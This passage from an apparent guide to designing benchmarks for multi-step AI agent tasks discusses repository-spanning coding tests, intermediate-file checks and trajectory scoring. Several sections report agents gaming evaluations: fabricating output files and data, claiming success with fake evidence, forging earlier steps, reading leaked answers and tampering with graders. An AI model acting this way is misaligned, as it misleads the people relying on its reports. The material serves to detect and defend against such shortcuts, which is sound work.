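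CrossSWE gives agents only the repositories that need changes, whereas WideSWE can add up to 20 others for context. The agent therefore also has to work out where the changes belong. The hidden tests, which the researchers revised where they demanded details the task had not requested, give each target repository $r$ a result $y_r$. This is 1 if all its fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass and 0 otherwise. The result for the task is the product over the set of target repositories $\mathcal{T}$:

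$$\text{Success} = \prod_{r \in \mathcal{T}} y_r$$

Requiring a fail-to-pass test in every target repository is a weaker check than testing every combination of patched and unpatched repositories. In the currency example, a ledger test might fail only because the billing tool doesn't yet return a currency. Changing the billing tool would then make the test pass without any change to the ledger. Running the tests on partly patched versions could reveal such cases, but Wang and colleagues describe running them only on the original code and the complete reference solution.

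A test in a repository doesn't prove that the repository itself has to change. One WideSWE task required a fix to streaming in two packages for Laravel, a framework for building websites. In one run, the agent put its fix in the framework itself, which was only a context repository. One of the packages then passed both of its fail-to-pass tests, although the other still failed all three of its own.

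CrossSWE also sorts its tasks by how the repositories relate. In 96 tasks, one repository provides something that another uses, while in the other 24, several repositories implement the same behaviour separately. For example, one task adds the same rule to the Go, Python and Ruby libraries of Sentry, an error-monitoring service. Each library needs its own change, but the Python code can work whether or not the Go code does. Tasks like this could pass CrossSWE's combination test even though no data moves between the repositories.

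Such tasks are a good test of whether an agent finds and finishes all the required work, but they don't test whether it can make two programs work together. Designers who include both kinds of task should report the results separately.

### Partial success and separate runs

GPT-5.6-sol running in Codex, the best of seven configurations, fully solved 42.50% of WideSWE's tasks and solved at least one target repository in 83.33% of them. Wang and colleagues describe this as a gap between progress in individual repositories and complete solutions.

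A gap of about this size would appear even if coordination added no difficulty. The agent solved 63.08% of the target repositories in two-repository tasks and 66.67% of those in three-repository tasks. If these successes were independent, it would solve every repository in about 39% of tasks and at least one in about 87%. The observed gap is slightly smaller, which suggests that the agent is more likely to solve one repository in a task when it solves another, as in CrossSWE.

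The failed runs are more informative. Two of the researchers independently sorted them into three categories and agreed on 91.2%. Of the 69 failures by GPT-5.6-sol in Codex:

- In 37.68%, the agent did not recognise a necessary change. In the Sentry task above, it decided that the target was the Go library. It passed all 14 fail-to-pass tests there but none of the 35 in Python and Ruby.
- In 2.90%, the agent recognised the work but did not deliver it. In a task involving the Godot game engine, it correctly traced the fault to Godot's code and then changed only the other repository.
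- In 59.42%, the agent changed every target repository but still failed the tests.

Only failures in the last category can come from incompatible changes on both sides, but the category also includes ordinary programming mistakes. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro edited all three target repositories and completed two, but its code in the third rejected an empty setting that the task explicitly allowed. The share of failures in each category also varies greatly between models. In 52.34% of its failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the work but did not deliver it, often because it kept investigating and never started writing code.

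The researchers then tested whether separate runs would help, using the 89 tasks whose instructions made sense for each repository on its own. In the joint condition, GPT-5.6-sol worked on all of a task's repositories in one run. In the independent condition, it had a separate run for each target repository and saw only that repository. A task counted as solved only if every run succeeded.

| Outcome | Tasks |
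|---|---|
| Solved in both conditions | 24 |
| Solved only in the joint condition | 12 |
| Solved only in the independent condition | 8 |
| Solved in neither condition | 45 |

The totals were therefore 36 tasks solved in the joint condition and 32 in the independent condition. This comparison, which CrossSWE lacks, gives no sign that working on the repositories together lowers the score. It doesn't establish an advantage for joint work either. Twenty tasks had different outcomes in the two conditions, with 12 favouring joint work and 8 favouring independent work. If each were equally likely to favour either condition, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

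The two conditions differed in more than coordination. Each independent run had the full budget, so the agent averaged 296.6 requests to the model per task, compared with 94.7 in the joint condition. However, the agent could not look at the other repositories during an independent run.

Both differences seem to matter. Of the 73 repositories that failed in the joint condition, the agent had left 20 unmodified, and it solved 12 of those when it worked on them separately. It solved only 5 of the 53 that it had tried to change. So separate runs mostly recovered work that the agent had overlooked. But in a task involving Ansible, an automation tool, the agent in the joint run read one repository's data model before writing a query for that model in the other repository. In the independent run, the agent could not see the model, and its query used the wrong table and field.

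### When both sides share the same mistake

Two repositories can work together and still both be wrong. One WideSWE task involves Sentry and Symbolicator, a service that makes crash reports readable. The task required Sentry to send Symbolicator a structured description of a Java exception, with a type and an optional module. The agent instead made Sentry send the exception's name as plain text and changed Symbolicator to expect that.

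The agent's version of Symbolicator passed 18 local tests, but none of them sent a structured exception in the new field. A helper function left the field at its default value, and a test the agent had added supplied plain text. When the hidden tests sent the required structure, Symbolicator rejected it and passed only one of six fail-to-pass tests. The task's other two target repositories passed all their fail-to-pass tests.

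A test that only connected the agent's Sentry to the agent's Symbolicator could have missed this mistake, because both used the same format. To catch it, the designer has to test each side separately with data in the format the task requires. The task also has to specify that format or let the agent find it in existing code. Otherwise, the hidden test would reject a reasonable alternative.

Testing each side separately is not enough either. In another task, one Python packaging tool writes information about a package and another reads it, and both have to distinguish a missing field from an empty one. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed both repositories and reported that their local tests passed, but its writer dropped the empty field. Claude Opus 5 fed the output of its writer to its reader, checked both cases and solved the task.

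Compatible programs can follow different rules, and designers should allow for this in their tests. In a task involving gRPC, a system for calling programs over a network, the correct Java code sends only positive time limits, while the correct Go code also accepts zero because older programs may still send it. A test that required both to treat zero the same way would reject this solution.

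## Verifying the files passed between steps

Designers can also test the connection between two steps by checking the file that one writes and the other reads. Suppose the refund agent has to save the overcharge in a file before it opens the ledger. Grading that file helps locate errors and can expose an agent that skipped the billing lookup and made up the amount.

Agents sometimes fabricate files. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents in *PRBench* to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers. Some agents wrote output files in the required format but filled them with invented data. The best agent, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions and 21% for data accuracy. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that command-line coding agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of their failed runs. They started doing so when the run could no longer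 recover, so designers should expect fabricated files mainly on tasks that an agent cannot complete.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

Suppose the file in the refund task is called overcharge.json and contains an order number and an amount. The table lists five checks on it, each of which assumes that the file has passed the checks above it.

| Check | Test for overcharge.json | What can still pass |
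|---|---|---|
| It exists | The file is in the right folder | An empty file |
| It has the right format | It contains an order number and a positive amount | Order 9999, 12.34 |
| It agrees with upstream data | The order number is the one in the ticket, and the amount is no more than the customer paid | Order 4417, 20.00 |
| It matches recomputation | The grader looks up the bill and also gets 36.20 | 36.20 from a leaked answer |
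| It carries a random token from an earlier step | It includes a code that the billing tool generated for this run | The right code, with 36.20 copied from somewhere other than the bill |

The first two checks provide almost no evidence that the agent did the work. Requiring a minimum number of records adds little, because an agent could invent them. *HEPTAPOD* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2025) grades a particle-physics simulation partly by whether the agent has produced at least 100 events at each of three stages. The final check is stricter and requires the results to peak within 10% of three particle masses. But those masses are inputs to the simulation, so an agent could in principle invent results with the right peaks.

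Comparing a file with the data from earlier steps catches fabrications that contradict that data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research report in which an agent claimed to have checked its findings against two catalogues of 30 and 14 items. The agent's code contained neither catalogue, only 10 and 11 features with scores that the agent had assigned. A language model that graded the report without looking at the code gave it full marks. A program that searched the agent's files for the two catalogues would have found neither.

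In recomputation, the grader produces the correct content independently, so a plausible guess such as 20.00 fails. An agent that has seen or memorised the answer can still pass. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, therefore hides the expected outputs and modifies some of the public tests. It also tests each step with cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that resubmits its old code gets no credit.

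Recomputation can't detect when an agent obtained a correct file in a forbidden way. *BenchShield* (2026) describes an agent that did this in a task about matching telecom records. The file passed ten tests of its structure and quality, and the run received full marks.

A random token can provide evidence that the agent carried out a required step. If the billing tool attaches a new eight-character hexadecimal code to each bill, there are $16^8$, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes, so an agent has practically no chance of guessing the right one. An overcharge of up to 100.00 is easier to guess because it has only 10,000 possible values. If the code appears nowhere except in the bill, its presence in overcharge.json shows that the agent read the bill during this run. The designer should also recompute the amount, because the code does not show that the amount is right.

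*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a more elaborate token. The software that runs the agent's tool calls writes a receipt for each one, recording the tool, its input and output, and the time, and signs it with a secret key that the language model cannot access. In a test with planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of misreported counts. Such a receipt would prove that the refund agent looked up the bill and would record what the tool returned, though the agent could still write something else in the file.

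### A log investigation in three steps

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses several of these checks to measure how often agents take shortcuts in chains of dependent steps. One group of tasks concerns a fault in an online service. The first three steps are:

1. The agent searches the service's log for an unusual period and saves its start and end times. The grader identifies the period itself and accepts answers within a tolerance.
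2. The agent extracts the trace IDs that meet certain conditions. A trace ID is a code that identifies one request throughout the log. The grader checks that the IDs fall inside the window from step 1, that no required ID is missing and that there are few extra ones.
3. The agent finds the contents of those requests, which are scattered over several files, and joins them to the trace IDs. The grader checks that every ID from step 2 appears with the correct record.

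Suppose the unusual period ran from 14:05 to 14:20. An agent that skipped the search might write 15:00 to 15:15, which has the right format but doesn't match the recomputed period. If it then invented trace IDs, it would find no matching records in step 3. If it instead took real IDs from the wrong hour, it could produce a complete set of joined records, but the grader would detect that the IDs fell outside the correct window.

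The benchmark enforces these dependencies with recomputed hashes. A file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, changes if even one character does. The grader works out what an earlier file should contain and compares its hash with the hash of the agent's file. In outline, the check for step $i$ is

$$H(o_i) = H\big(f_i(D, o_{i-1})\big)$$

where $o_i$ is the agent's file, $o_{i-1}$ is the file from the previous step, $D$ is the source data, $f_i$ is the correct procedure and $H$ is the hash function. An agent that forges the trace IDs fails at step 2, and it cannot earn credit for the whole chain by doing step 3 well.

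The recomputation provides the protection, and the hash is just a compact way to compare files. If the grader accepted a hash the agent supplied, the agent could invent a window and hash it.

Hashes also require an exact match, which conflicts with the tolerance in step 1. A window that starts one second late may be acceptable but will have a different hash. A designer can round the times before hashing them, or compute the correct trace IDs from the agent's window once the grader has accepted it.

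Matching hashes do not prove that the agent wrote the files in order. The agent could collect the records first, work out the window afterwards, and still produce the same three files. If the order matters, the software can withhold the materials for step 2 until the agent has passed step 1. In a more secure version of Thaman's benchmark, the software copies each finished file to a folder that the agent can read but not change, and the next step uses that copy.

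### How often agents took shortcuts

The benchmark has four task families: investigating logs, building data pipelines, optimising programs and reconstructing datasets from fragments. Each family has six steps. Thaman tested 13 models on 40 separate task instances each, plus 35 chains of one to seven steps. The agents could run commands and edit files but had no internet access, and the prompt did not mention monitoring.

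The software logged the agents' commands and file access, then applied fixed rules to flag six types of exploit, including using leaked answers, tampering with the grading, and skipping or forging earlier steps. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their exploit rates on the standard tasks ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table shows six of the models.

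| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder tasks offered the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for every model. Thaman concludes that shortcuts become more attractive as the honest solution gets longer.

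Skipping or forging earlier work was the largest category of exploits, at 31%. In one data-pipeline run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted an empty model file and invented accuracy scores instead of training the predictive model the task required. These outputs passed the visible check, which tested only that they existed and had the right format, but a hidden check that recomputed the results exposed them.

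The 31% is a share of all detected exploits, including those that earned no credit, so it measures what agents tried. Many of the forgeries will have failed because the benchmark recomputes files. More would have earned credit if it had checked only formats.

Small differences between the models mean little. Some of the rates are lower than the stated sample sizes allow. DeepSeek-V3's rate on data pipelines is 0.4%, but with 60 separately scored steps in that family and at most 35 chains, a single exploit would give a rate of about 1%. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is much larger and appears in all four families. The two models share a base model but were trained differently afterward, with R1-Zero relying on reinforcement learning.

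Newer models also take shortcuts. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, left the reference solutions and tests for 89 command-line tasks in a folder labelled as grading material. Without a warning, GPT-5.6-sol opened these files in 34.5% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general warning against unintended solutions, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6-sol but rose to 59.8% for Gemini. These rates aren't comparable with Thaman's, because reading an answer is a different shortcut from forging a file. They also may not apply to the latest models, since Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found that violations on one programming benchmark peaked at 73% with Claude Fable 5 and then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1.

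### The jump at the fifth step

Thaman found few exploits in chains of one or two steps and moderately more in chains of three or four. The exploit rate jumped to an average of 8.1% in chains of five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains.

Some increase is inevitable, because a longer chain gives the agent more opportunities. If an agent takes a shortcut at each step with probability $p$, the chance of at least one shortcut in $L$ steps is

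$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

A rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to a $p$ of about 1.7%. The same $p$ would give 6.5% at length four and 11.2% at length seven, a steady rise.

Thaman attributes the jump to the tasks' structure. In all four families, step 5 is the first that the grader evaluates on data or conditions the agent cannot see. In the log investigation, for example, the agent writes a script to repair faulty requests, and the grader runs it on hidden requests. Agents can check their own work in the first four steps but not in the fifth, which may make a shortcut more tempting.

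This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of hidden data from that of chain length. A designer could separate them by putting the hidden-data step second in some chains, or by building five-step chains in which agents can check every result. The benchmark's chains of small, deterministic tasks, such as validating dates and comparing version numbers, come close to the second design. The exploit rate on these chains also rose with length but averaged only 2.3% at length five. This suggests that length matters somewhat even without hidden data, although the small tasks are also easier.

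The jump is based on few runs. Each model attempted five chains of each length, making 65 chains of length five, so the 8.1% rate represents about five exploits. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2.5% to 17%. It is also unclear what a seventh step consists of, since each family has six.

### Four defences and their combined effect

Thaman then tested four ways to make the benchmark harder to exploit, first separately and then together.

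| Defence | What changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | File names change with each task instance, or a random code has to pass through the files | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader demands further evidence that the agent carried out each step, such as a log or a token | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the files that the current step needs | 4.1% |
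| Protected grading | The agent cannot change the grading files, and the grader rejects any malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

The benchmark already compared files with recomputed hashes before Thaman added step verification. The fall from 6.5% to 4.4% therefore reflects the additional evidence and does not measure the value of recomputation.

The defences work well together. If each removed the same proportion of exploits regardless of the others, the combined rate would be

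$$6.5\% \times 0.80 \times 0.68 \times 0.63 \times 0.58 \approx 1.3\%$$

The actual rate was slightly lower, which suggests that the defences mostly stop different exploits. The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 13 models' 4.6% average on standard tasks, so this comparison probably also included harder tasks.

Task success barely changed, from 83.2% without the defences to 82.8% with all four. It would have fallen by 5.7 percentage points if every prevented exploit had been earning a pass and the agents had failed without it. Most of these agents must therefore have either solved the task honestly once the exploit was blocked or been failing even with it. The result also indicates that the defences rarely interfered with honest work.

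### Grading later steps after an early mistake

Agents also produce wrong files by mistake, and the designer has to decide how these errors affect the grades for later steps. If the refund agent misreads the bill and saves 32.60, it may then enter that amount in the ledger. The entry is wrong, but the agent performed the last step correctly.

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on building data pipelines in which each table depends on earlier ones, and scores them in two ways. For the component score, the grader tests each part of the pipeline separately, using correct versions of the earlier tables. For the cascading failure score, a part gets no credit if anything upstream of it is wrong. On tasks that involved building a whole pipeline, GPT-5 scored 61.98 by the first method and 30.79 by the second.

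The researchers conclude that agents struggle most with coordinating the whole pipeline. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, as with CrossSWE's joint tasks, because two parts that are each right 62% of the time will both be right only 38% of the time if their errors are independent. The two scores are more useful for locating faults, because a part that works with correct inputs but fails in the full pipeline must have received a bad table.

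Menzo and colleagues give partial credit only up to the first failure. Their score for a run is

$$R = \sum_i w_i \prod_{\ell \le i} S_\ell$$

where $S_\ell$ is 1 if the agent passes stage $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The final result has a weight of 0.5. An agent that completes every earlier stage but gets the wrong particle masses therefore scores 0.5, as happened in three of ten runs when GPT-OSS-120B had specialised physics tools.

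### Steps that a grader cannot recompute

Recomputation works best when a step always gives the same output for the same input. A step that involves random simulation, a language model or a live web service may give a different result each time. Basu's system reruns only deterministic work such as arithmetic and data transformations.

Many simulations are repeatable if they use a fixed random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. Thaman's data-pipeline tasks require deterministic training so that it can be repeated. But a grader can repeat an agent's own simulation only with the seed and a record of what ran. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, found that 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release seeds and execution records.

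When a run can't be repeated exactly, the grader can check a property that every correct run should share, as Menzo and colleagues do with the three mass peaks. This allows for legitimate differences between runs, but it also makes fabrication easier, because fabricated output only needs to have that property to pass.

The specification must also lead to a single answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which agents load business data and transform it into specified tables. For 30 columns, the researchers could not reproduce the reference values with any reasonable query. Three engineers then wrote their own queries for these columns, and any two of them agreed on an average of only 57.8% of the columns. The researchers removed the columns because they had no reliable values to replace the original references.

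### Correct work in an unexpected form

A strict grader can reject a correct file because of how the agent wrote it. Zanoli and colleagues found this in 156 of the 660 columns the original grader had marked wrong. The agent had used a different number format, rounding, row order or way of recording missing values. In one case, it gave Aruba's economic growth rate as 0.0441, while the reference answer was 4.41, in per cent. Correcting the comparison script alone raised the success rate of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 22.66% to 30.05%.

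Menzo and colleagues avoid much of this problem by accepting several file formats and any file name, but they still require a particular sequence of intermediate results. Some physics programs can go straight from the theoretical model to the final particles. If an agent used one and saved only its final output, it would leave no file for the intermediate stage. Under the scoring formula, it would lose credit for that stage and everything after it, even if its masses were correct.

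The refund agent could have the same difficulty, since it might look up the bill and write to the ledger in a single script without creating overcharge.json. If the designer only wants to know whether the agent consulted the bill, the ledger entry could include the bill's random code, and the agent would not need to save an intermediate file.

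## Scoring the sequence of actions

A random code in the ledger entry shows that the agent read the bill, but not what else it did. Suppose the ledger accepts entries only from an agent that has logged in, and the refund agent makes these five calls:

1. It opens ticket T-81 and finds order 4417.
2. It looks up the order in the billing tool and gets an overcharge of 36.20.
3. It tries to record the refund, but the ledger rejects the call because the agent has not logged in.
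4. It logs in.
5. It records a refund of 36.20 for order 4417.

The ledger ends up correct, but whether the run gets full marks depends on how the designer scores the trajectory, because the usual methods treat call 3 differently.

### Matching a reference sequence

The simplest method compares the agent's calls with a reference solution, which here would be ticket, bill, login, refund. An exact comparison fails the five-call run because of the extra call. A looser rule allows extra calls as long as the reference calls appear in order, so the run passes.

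Both rules reject correct work done in a different order from the reference, even when the order doesn't matter. For example, an agent may correctly log in before opening the ticket but still depart from the reference path. If a task needs four independent lookups before a final write, there are $4! = 24$ valid orders, and only one matches a single reference. Matching can also accept bad work. If the grader compares only tool names, a refund of the wrong amount, such as 63.20, passes.

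### Milestones and minefields

API-Bank and several other early benchmarks relied on predefined trajectories. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, replaced them with milestones, which are events that must happen during a run, and minefields, which are events that must not. Their benchmark has 34 tools and 1,032 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

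1. The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The first two can happen in either order. For each milestone, the grader measures how closely each turn of the run resembles it, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then looks for the assignment of milestones to turns that gives the highest average similarity without breaking the required order. Minefields work the same way, except that touching one cancels everything:

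$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbf{1}[\text{score}_{M-} = 0]$$

Here $\text{score}_{M+}$ is the average for the milestones and $\text{score}_{M-}$ is the average for the minefields. In one scenario, the agent has to calculate a time difference but has no tool that gives the current time. Calling the time-difference tool is a minefield because the agent would have to invent the current time. GPT-4 made up a timestamp, called the tool and scored 0.

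If the milestones were the ticket, the bill, the login and the ledger entry, the refund run would get full marks, because calls 1, 2, 4 and 5 reach them in order. The rejected call would not lower the score, and neither would fifty unnecessary lookups, because Lu and colleagues leave efficiency out of the score and report the number of turns separately.

Even with milestones, an agent can lose credit for taking a valid route that the designer overlooked. If the agent in the messaging scenario asked the user for the phone number instead of searching the contacts, it could send the right message and still lose credit for the second milestone. Writing milestones that avoid this takes close knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which Lu and colleagues say makes the benchmark harder to expand. One expert wrote the scenarios and another played the agent to test them.

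A different weakness of minefields is that an agent can avoid them by doing very little. Mistral-7B got the highest score, 76.8, on tasks that were impossible with the available tools, but only 9.5 on tasks that needed several tool calls. GPT-4o scored 42.0 and 80.1, respectively. The researchers call Mistral's result a side effect of its poor tool use. A minefield score is therefore informative only alongside a score on tasks that can be completed.

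### Dependency order and a model as judge

A program can also check order from the dependency graph. For each arrow from A to B, it checks that a successful call to A came before the call to B. This accepts every order the dependencies allow, but it rejects an agent that got the value B needs from a legitimate source missing from the graph. It also accepts an agent that made the right calls in the right order but passed the wrong value from one to the next.

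*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides scoring between rules and a language model. Its 104 tasks use 250 tools on 28 live servers, and each task comes with ten irrelevant servers as distractions. The paper lists dependency order among the rule-based checks, but the rules it defines cover only whether the tool exists, whether the arguments have the right format, and whether the call runs without an error. The five-call refund run would score 100%, 100% and 80% on these checks.

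The judge, o4-mini, receives the task, a more explicit version of it that the agent never saw, an analysis of the dependencies, a summary of the trajectory and the final answer. It rates six aspects of the run from 1 to 10, including whether the agent respected the dependencies between tools. It repeats the rating five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the scores are averaged over the five ratings.

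A judge can accept a route that the rules don't cover. But o4-mini also wrote the dependency analysis when it generated the tasks, so if it included a dependency that does not exist, it may later penalise an agent for ignoring it. People inspected the tasks and the analyses, which reduces this risk. The summary can also cause errors, because the judge can't trace a value that the summary leaves out.

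The rules barely separate strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-ranked of 20 models, named an existing tool in 96.1% of its calls, and 90.9% of its calls ran successfully. GPT-5, the highest-ranked, reached 100% and 99.1%. The judge's scores for dependencies differed much more, at 0.221 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.649 for GPT-5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Percentages of calls can also make long runs look more reliable than they are. GPT-5 made an average of 78.9 calls per task. If each call independently had a 99.1% chance of running successfully, the chance of getting through 79 calls without a failure would be

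$$0.991^{79} \approx 0.49$$

So an agent with a nearly perfect rate per call could still have a failed call in half of its runs.

### Human labels for each step

People can judge steps that are hard to capture in rules. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labelled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories from five models. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

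The neutral label, 0, lets an agent explore without being penalized. Call 3 in the refund run would probably get 0 if the agent could discover the login requirement only by trying the call, and −1 if the tool's description stated the requirement. Call 4 would get +1, because correcting an earlier mistake counts as progress.

Under an error-propagation rule, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. If the agent looked up order 4471 instead of 4417, both the lookup and the later ledger entry would get −1, even though the agent copied the amount correctly. The rule stops an agent from earning credit for building on an error, but it makes the labels a poor measure of how well the agent carried out each later step.

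Steps labelled −1 also occur in successful runs, where they made up 3.8% of steps on BFCL, 8.0% on τ²-bench, 12.4% on GAIA and 14.0% on HotpotQA.

The share of correct steps can be a misleading score. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks. An agent that takes one correct step and stops scores 100%, while one that takes nine correct steps and one incorrect step scores 90%. Fan and colleagues therefore also use the position of the first error when they test models as graders.

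In those tests, automatic graders were not accurate enough to replace the annotators. The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched 81.6% of the human labels but identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of trajectories. The models had particular trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct.

Imperfect step labels may still help a model choose between several attempts. On GAIA, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked a correct answer from eight candidates 56.6% of the time when it judged only the outcomes, and 64.2% of the time when it also used its own step labels. This is weak evidence, because the percentages fit a set of 53 questions, which would make the gain four questions.

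### Executable prefixes

Designers can look for the point where a run first went wrong, without human labels or a model's opinion, by checking whether each tool call was possible when the agent made it. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments have the right format, the values it refers to exist, and the environment is in a state that allows the call. An executable prefix is an opening part of a run in which every call meets these conditions.

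The checker replays the calls in order from the environment's initial state and stops at the first invalid one. It uses fixed rules and no language model. Because it doesn't compare the run with a reference solution, it accepts any sequence of valid calls.

In the refund run, calls 1, 2, 4 and 5 are valid and call 3 is not. The prefixes of length 1 and 2 are executable. Those of length 3, 4 and 5 are not, because they contain call 3, even if the agent later repairs the mistake.

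Rezaeian and colleagues summarise runs with five measures. Let $n_i$ be the number of calls in run $i$ and $N$ the number of runs.

First-error depth, $d_i$, is the position of the first invalid call. If there is none, it is $n_i + 1$.

The survival curve gives the share of all runs that reach depth $k$ with every call so far valid:

$$S(k) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } d_i > k}{N}$$

The trajectory executability rate (TER) is the share of runs with no invalid call:

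$$\text{TER} = \frac{\text{number of runs with } d_i = n_i + 1}{N}$$

The normalised area gives partial credit for the part of each run before the first error:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{d_1 - 1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{d_N - 1}{n_N}\right)$$

The recovery rate is the share of runs with an invalid call that still complete the task.

The next table gives these measures for the five-call run, for a second run in which the agent logs in at the right time and needs only four calls, and for both runs combined.

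| Measure | Five-call run | Four-call run | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-error depth | 3 | 5 | 4 (mean) |
| Survival at depths 1 to 5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| TER | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normalised area | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/4 = 1 | 0.7 |
| Recovery rate | 1 | Undefined | 1 |

The survival curve falls between depths 4 and 5 because one run ends after four calls, even though neither run makes a new mistake there. Since the curve can fall either when agents fail or when they finish, Rezaeian and colleagues also calculate the share of valid prefixes among only the runs that reach each depth.

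The area depends more on when a mistake happens than on how serious it is. In one example, an agent tries to delete a contact using the phone number instead of the contact's identifier. The tool rejects the call, so the agent looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. This run has an area of 0 because the error came first, while the refund run has an area of 0.4 because its equally harmless error came later.

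Some tasks make an invalid call likely. Lu and colleagues built ToolSandbox partly around hidden dependencies that agents discover by trial and error. In the messaging scenario, an agent that tries to send the message, gets a connection error, turns on the mobile service and tries again reaches all four milestones, but its TER is 0.

### Success after an invalid call

Rezaeian and colleagues applied these measures to 564 tasks: 200 from BFCL v3, 200 from ToolSandbox, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in the basic set of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Three models attempted each task with four agent designs, for a total of 6,768 runs. The first design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second writes a plan but does not have to follow it. The third follows its plan without checking it. In the fourth, a language model checks the plan before the agent acts and can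 send it back for revision.

These are the results for GPT-5.4 on BFCL v3:

| Agent design | Runs with an invalid call, of 200 | TER | Normalised area | Recovery rate | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Optional plan | 44 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Unchecked plan | 106 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Checked plan | 12 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

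Someone who saw only the last column would consider the two designs that follow a plan equally good. But with the unchecked plan, more than half of the runs contained an invalid call. A simple identity shows how many of those runs must have recovered:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = qs + (1-q)r$$

Here $q$ is the TER, $s$ is the success rate among runs with no invalid call, and $r$ is the recovery rate. Since $s$ cannot be greater than 1,

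$$r \geq \frac{0.94 - 0.47}{1 - 0.47} \approx 0.89$$

These rounded figures imply that at least 89% of the runs with an invalid call recovered. The recovery rate in the table is slightly lower because the 0.94 is rounded up. The rates imply that all 94 clean runs and 93 of the other 106 succeeded, for a total of 187 out of 200. About half of the successes came after an invalid call. The share was higher for Llama 4 Maverick with an unchecked plan, which completed 148 tasks, 138 of them after an invalid call.

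With GPT-5.4 on BFCL, nearly nine in ten runs recovered with an unchecked plan, while none did under the other three designs. Following a plan seems unlikely to make an agent that much better at repairs. Perhaps unchecked plans cause milder errors that an agent can easily fix, such as using a value slightly too early. The researchers labelled the cause of each first failure, so comparing those labels between designs could test this explanation.

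Compared with following the plan unchecked, checking it raised the TER for all three models on BFCL and ToolSandbox but had no consistent benefit on τ³-bench. In a separate τ³-bench test with GPT-5.4 as the checker, checking changed the TER by 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.030) and added about 177 seconds per task. The researchers suggest that plans go out of date when a customer keeps supplying new information. They ran each task only once per model and design, so the results don't show how much an agent's performance varies between runs of the same task.

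### Valid calls that do no useful work

An executable call may still be unnecessary. An agent can have a TER of 1 even if it opens the bill for order 4471 by mistake or opens the correct bill ten times. To find out whether a call was needed, the designer still has to remove the tool or look for another source of the information.

Unnecessary calls can even raise the normalised area. If the refund agent makes five pointless but valid lookups before its original five calls, the first error moves from position 3 of 5 to position 8 of 10, and the area rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Stopping early also improves scores, as it does with human labels. An agent that opens the ticket and then stops has a TER of 1 even though it issues no refund. Designers should report these measures alongside final success and the number of calls.

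One script can contain many calls, so comparisons between agents are fair only if the checker counts calls the same way for all of them.

### Grading the outcome or the process

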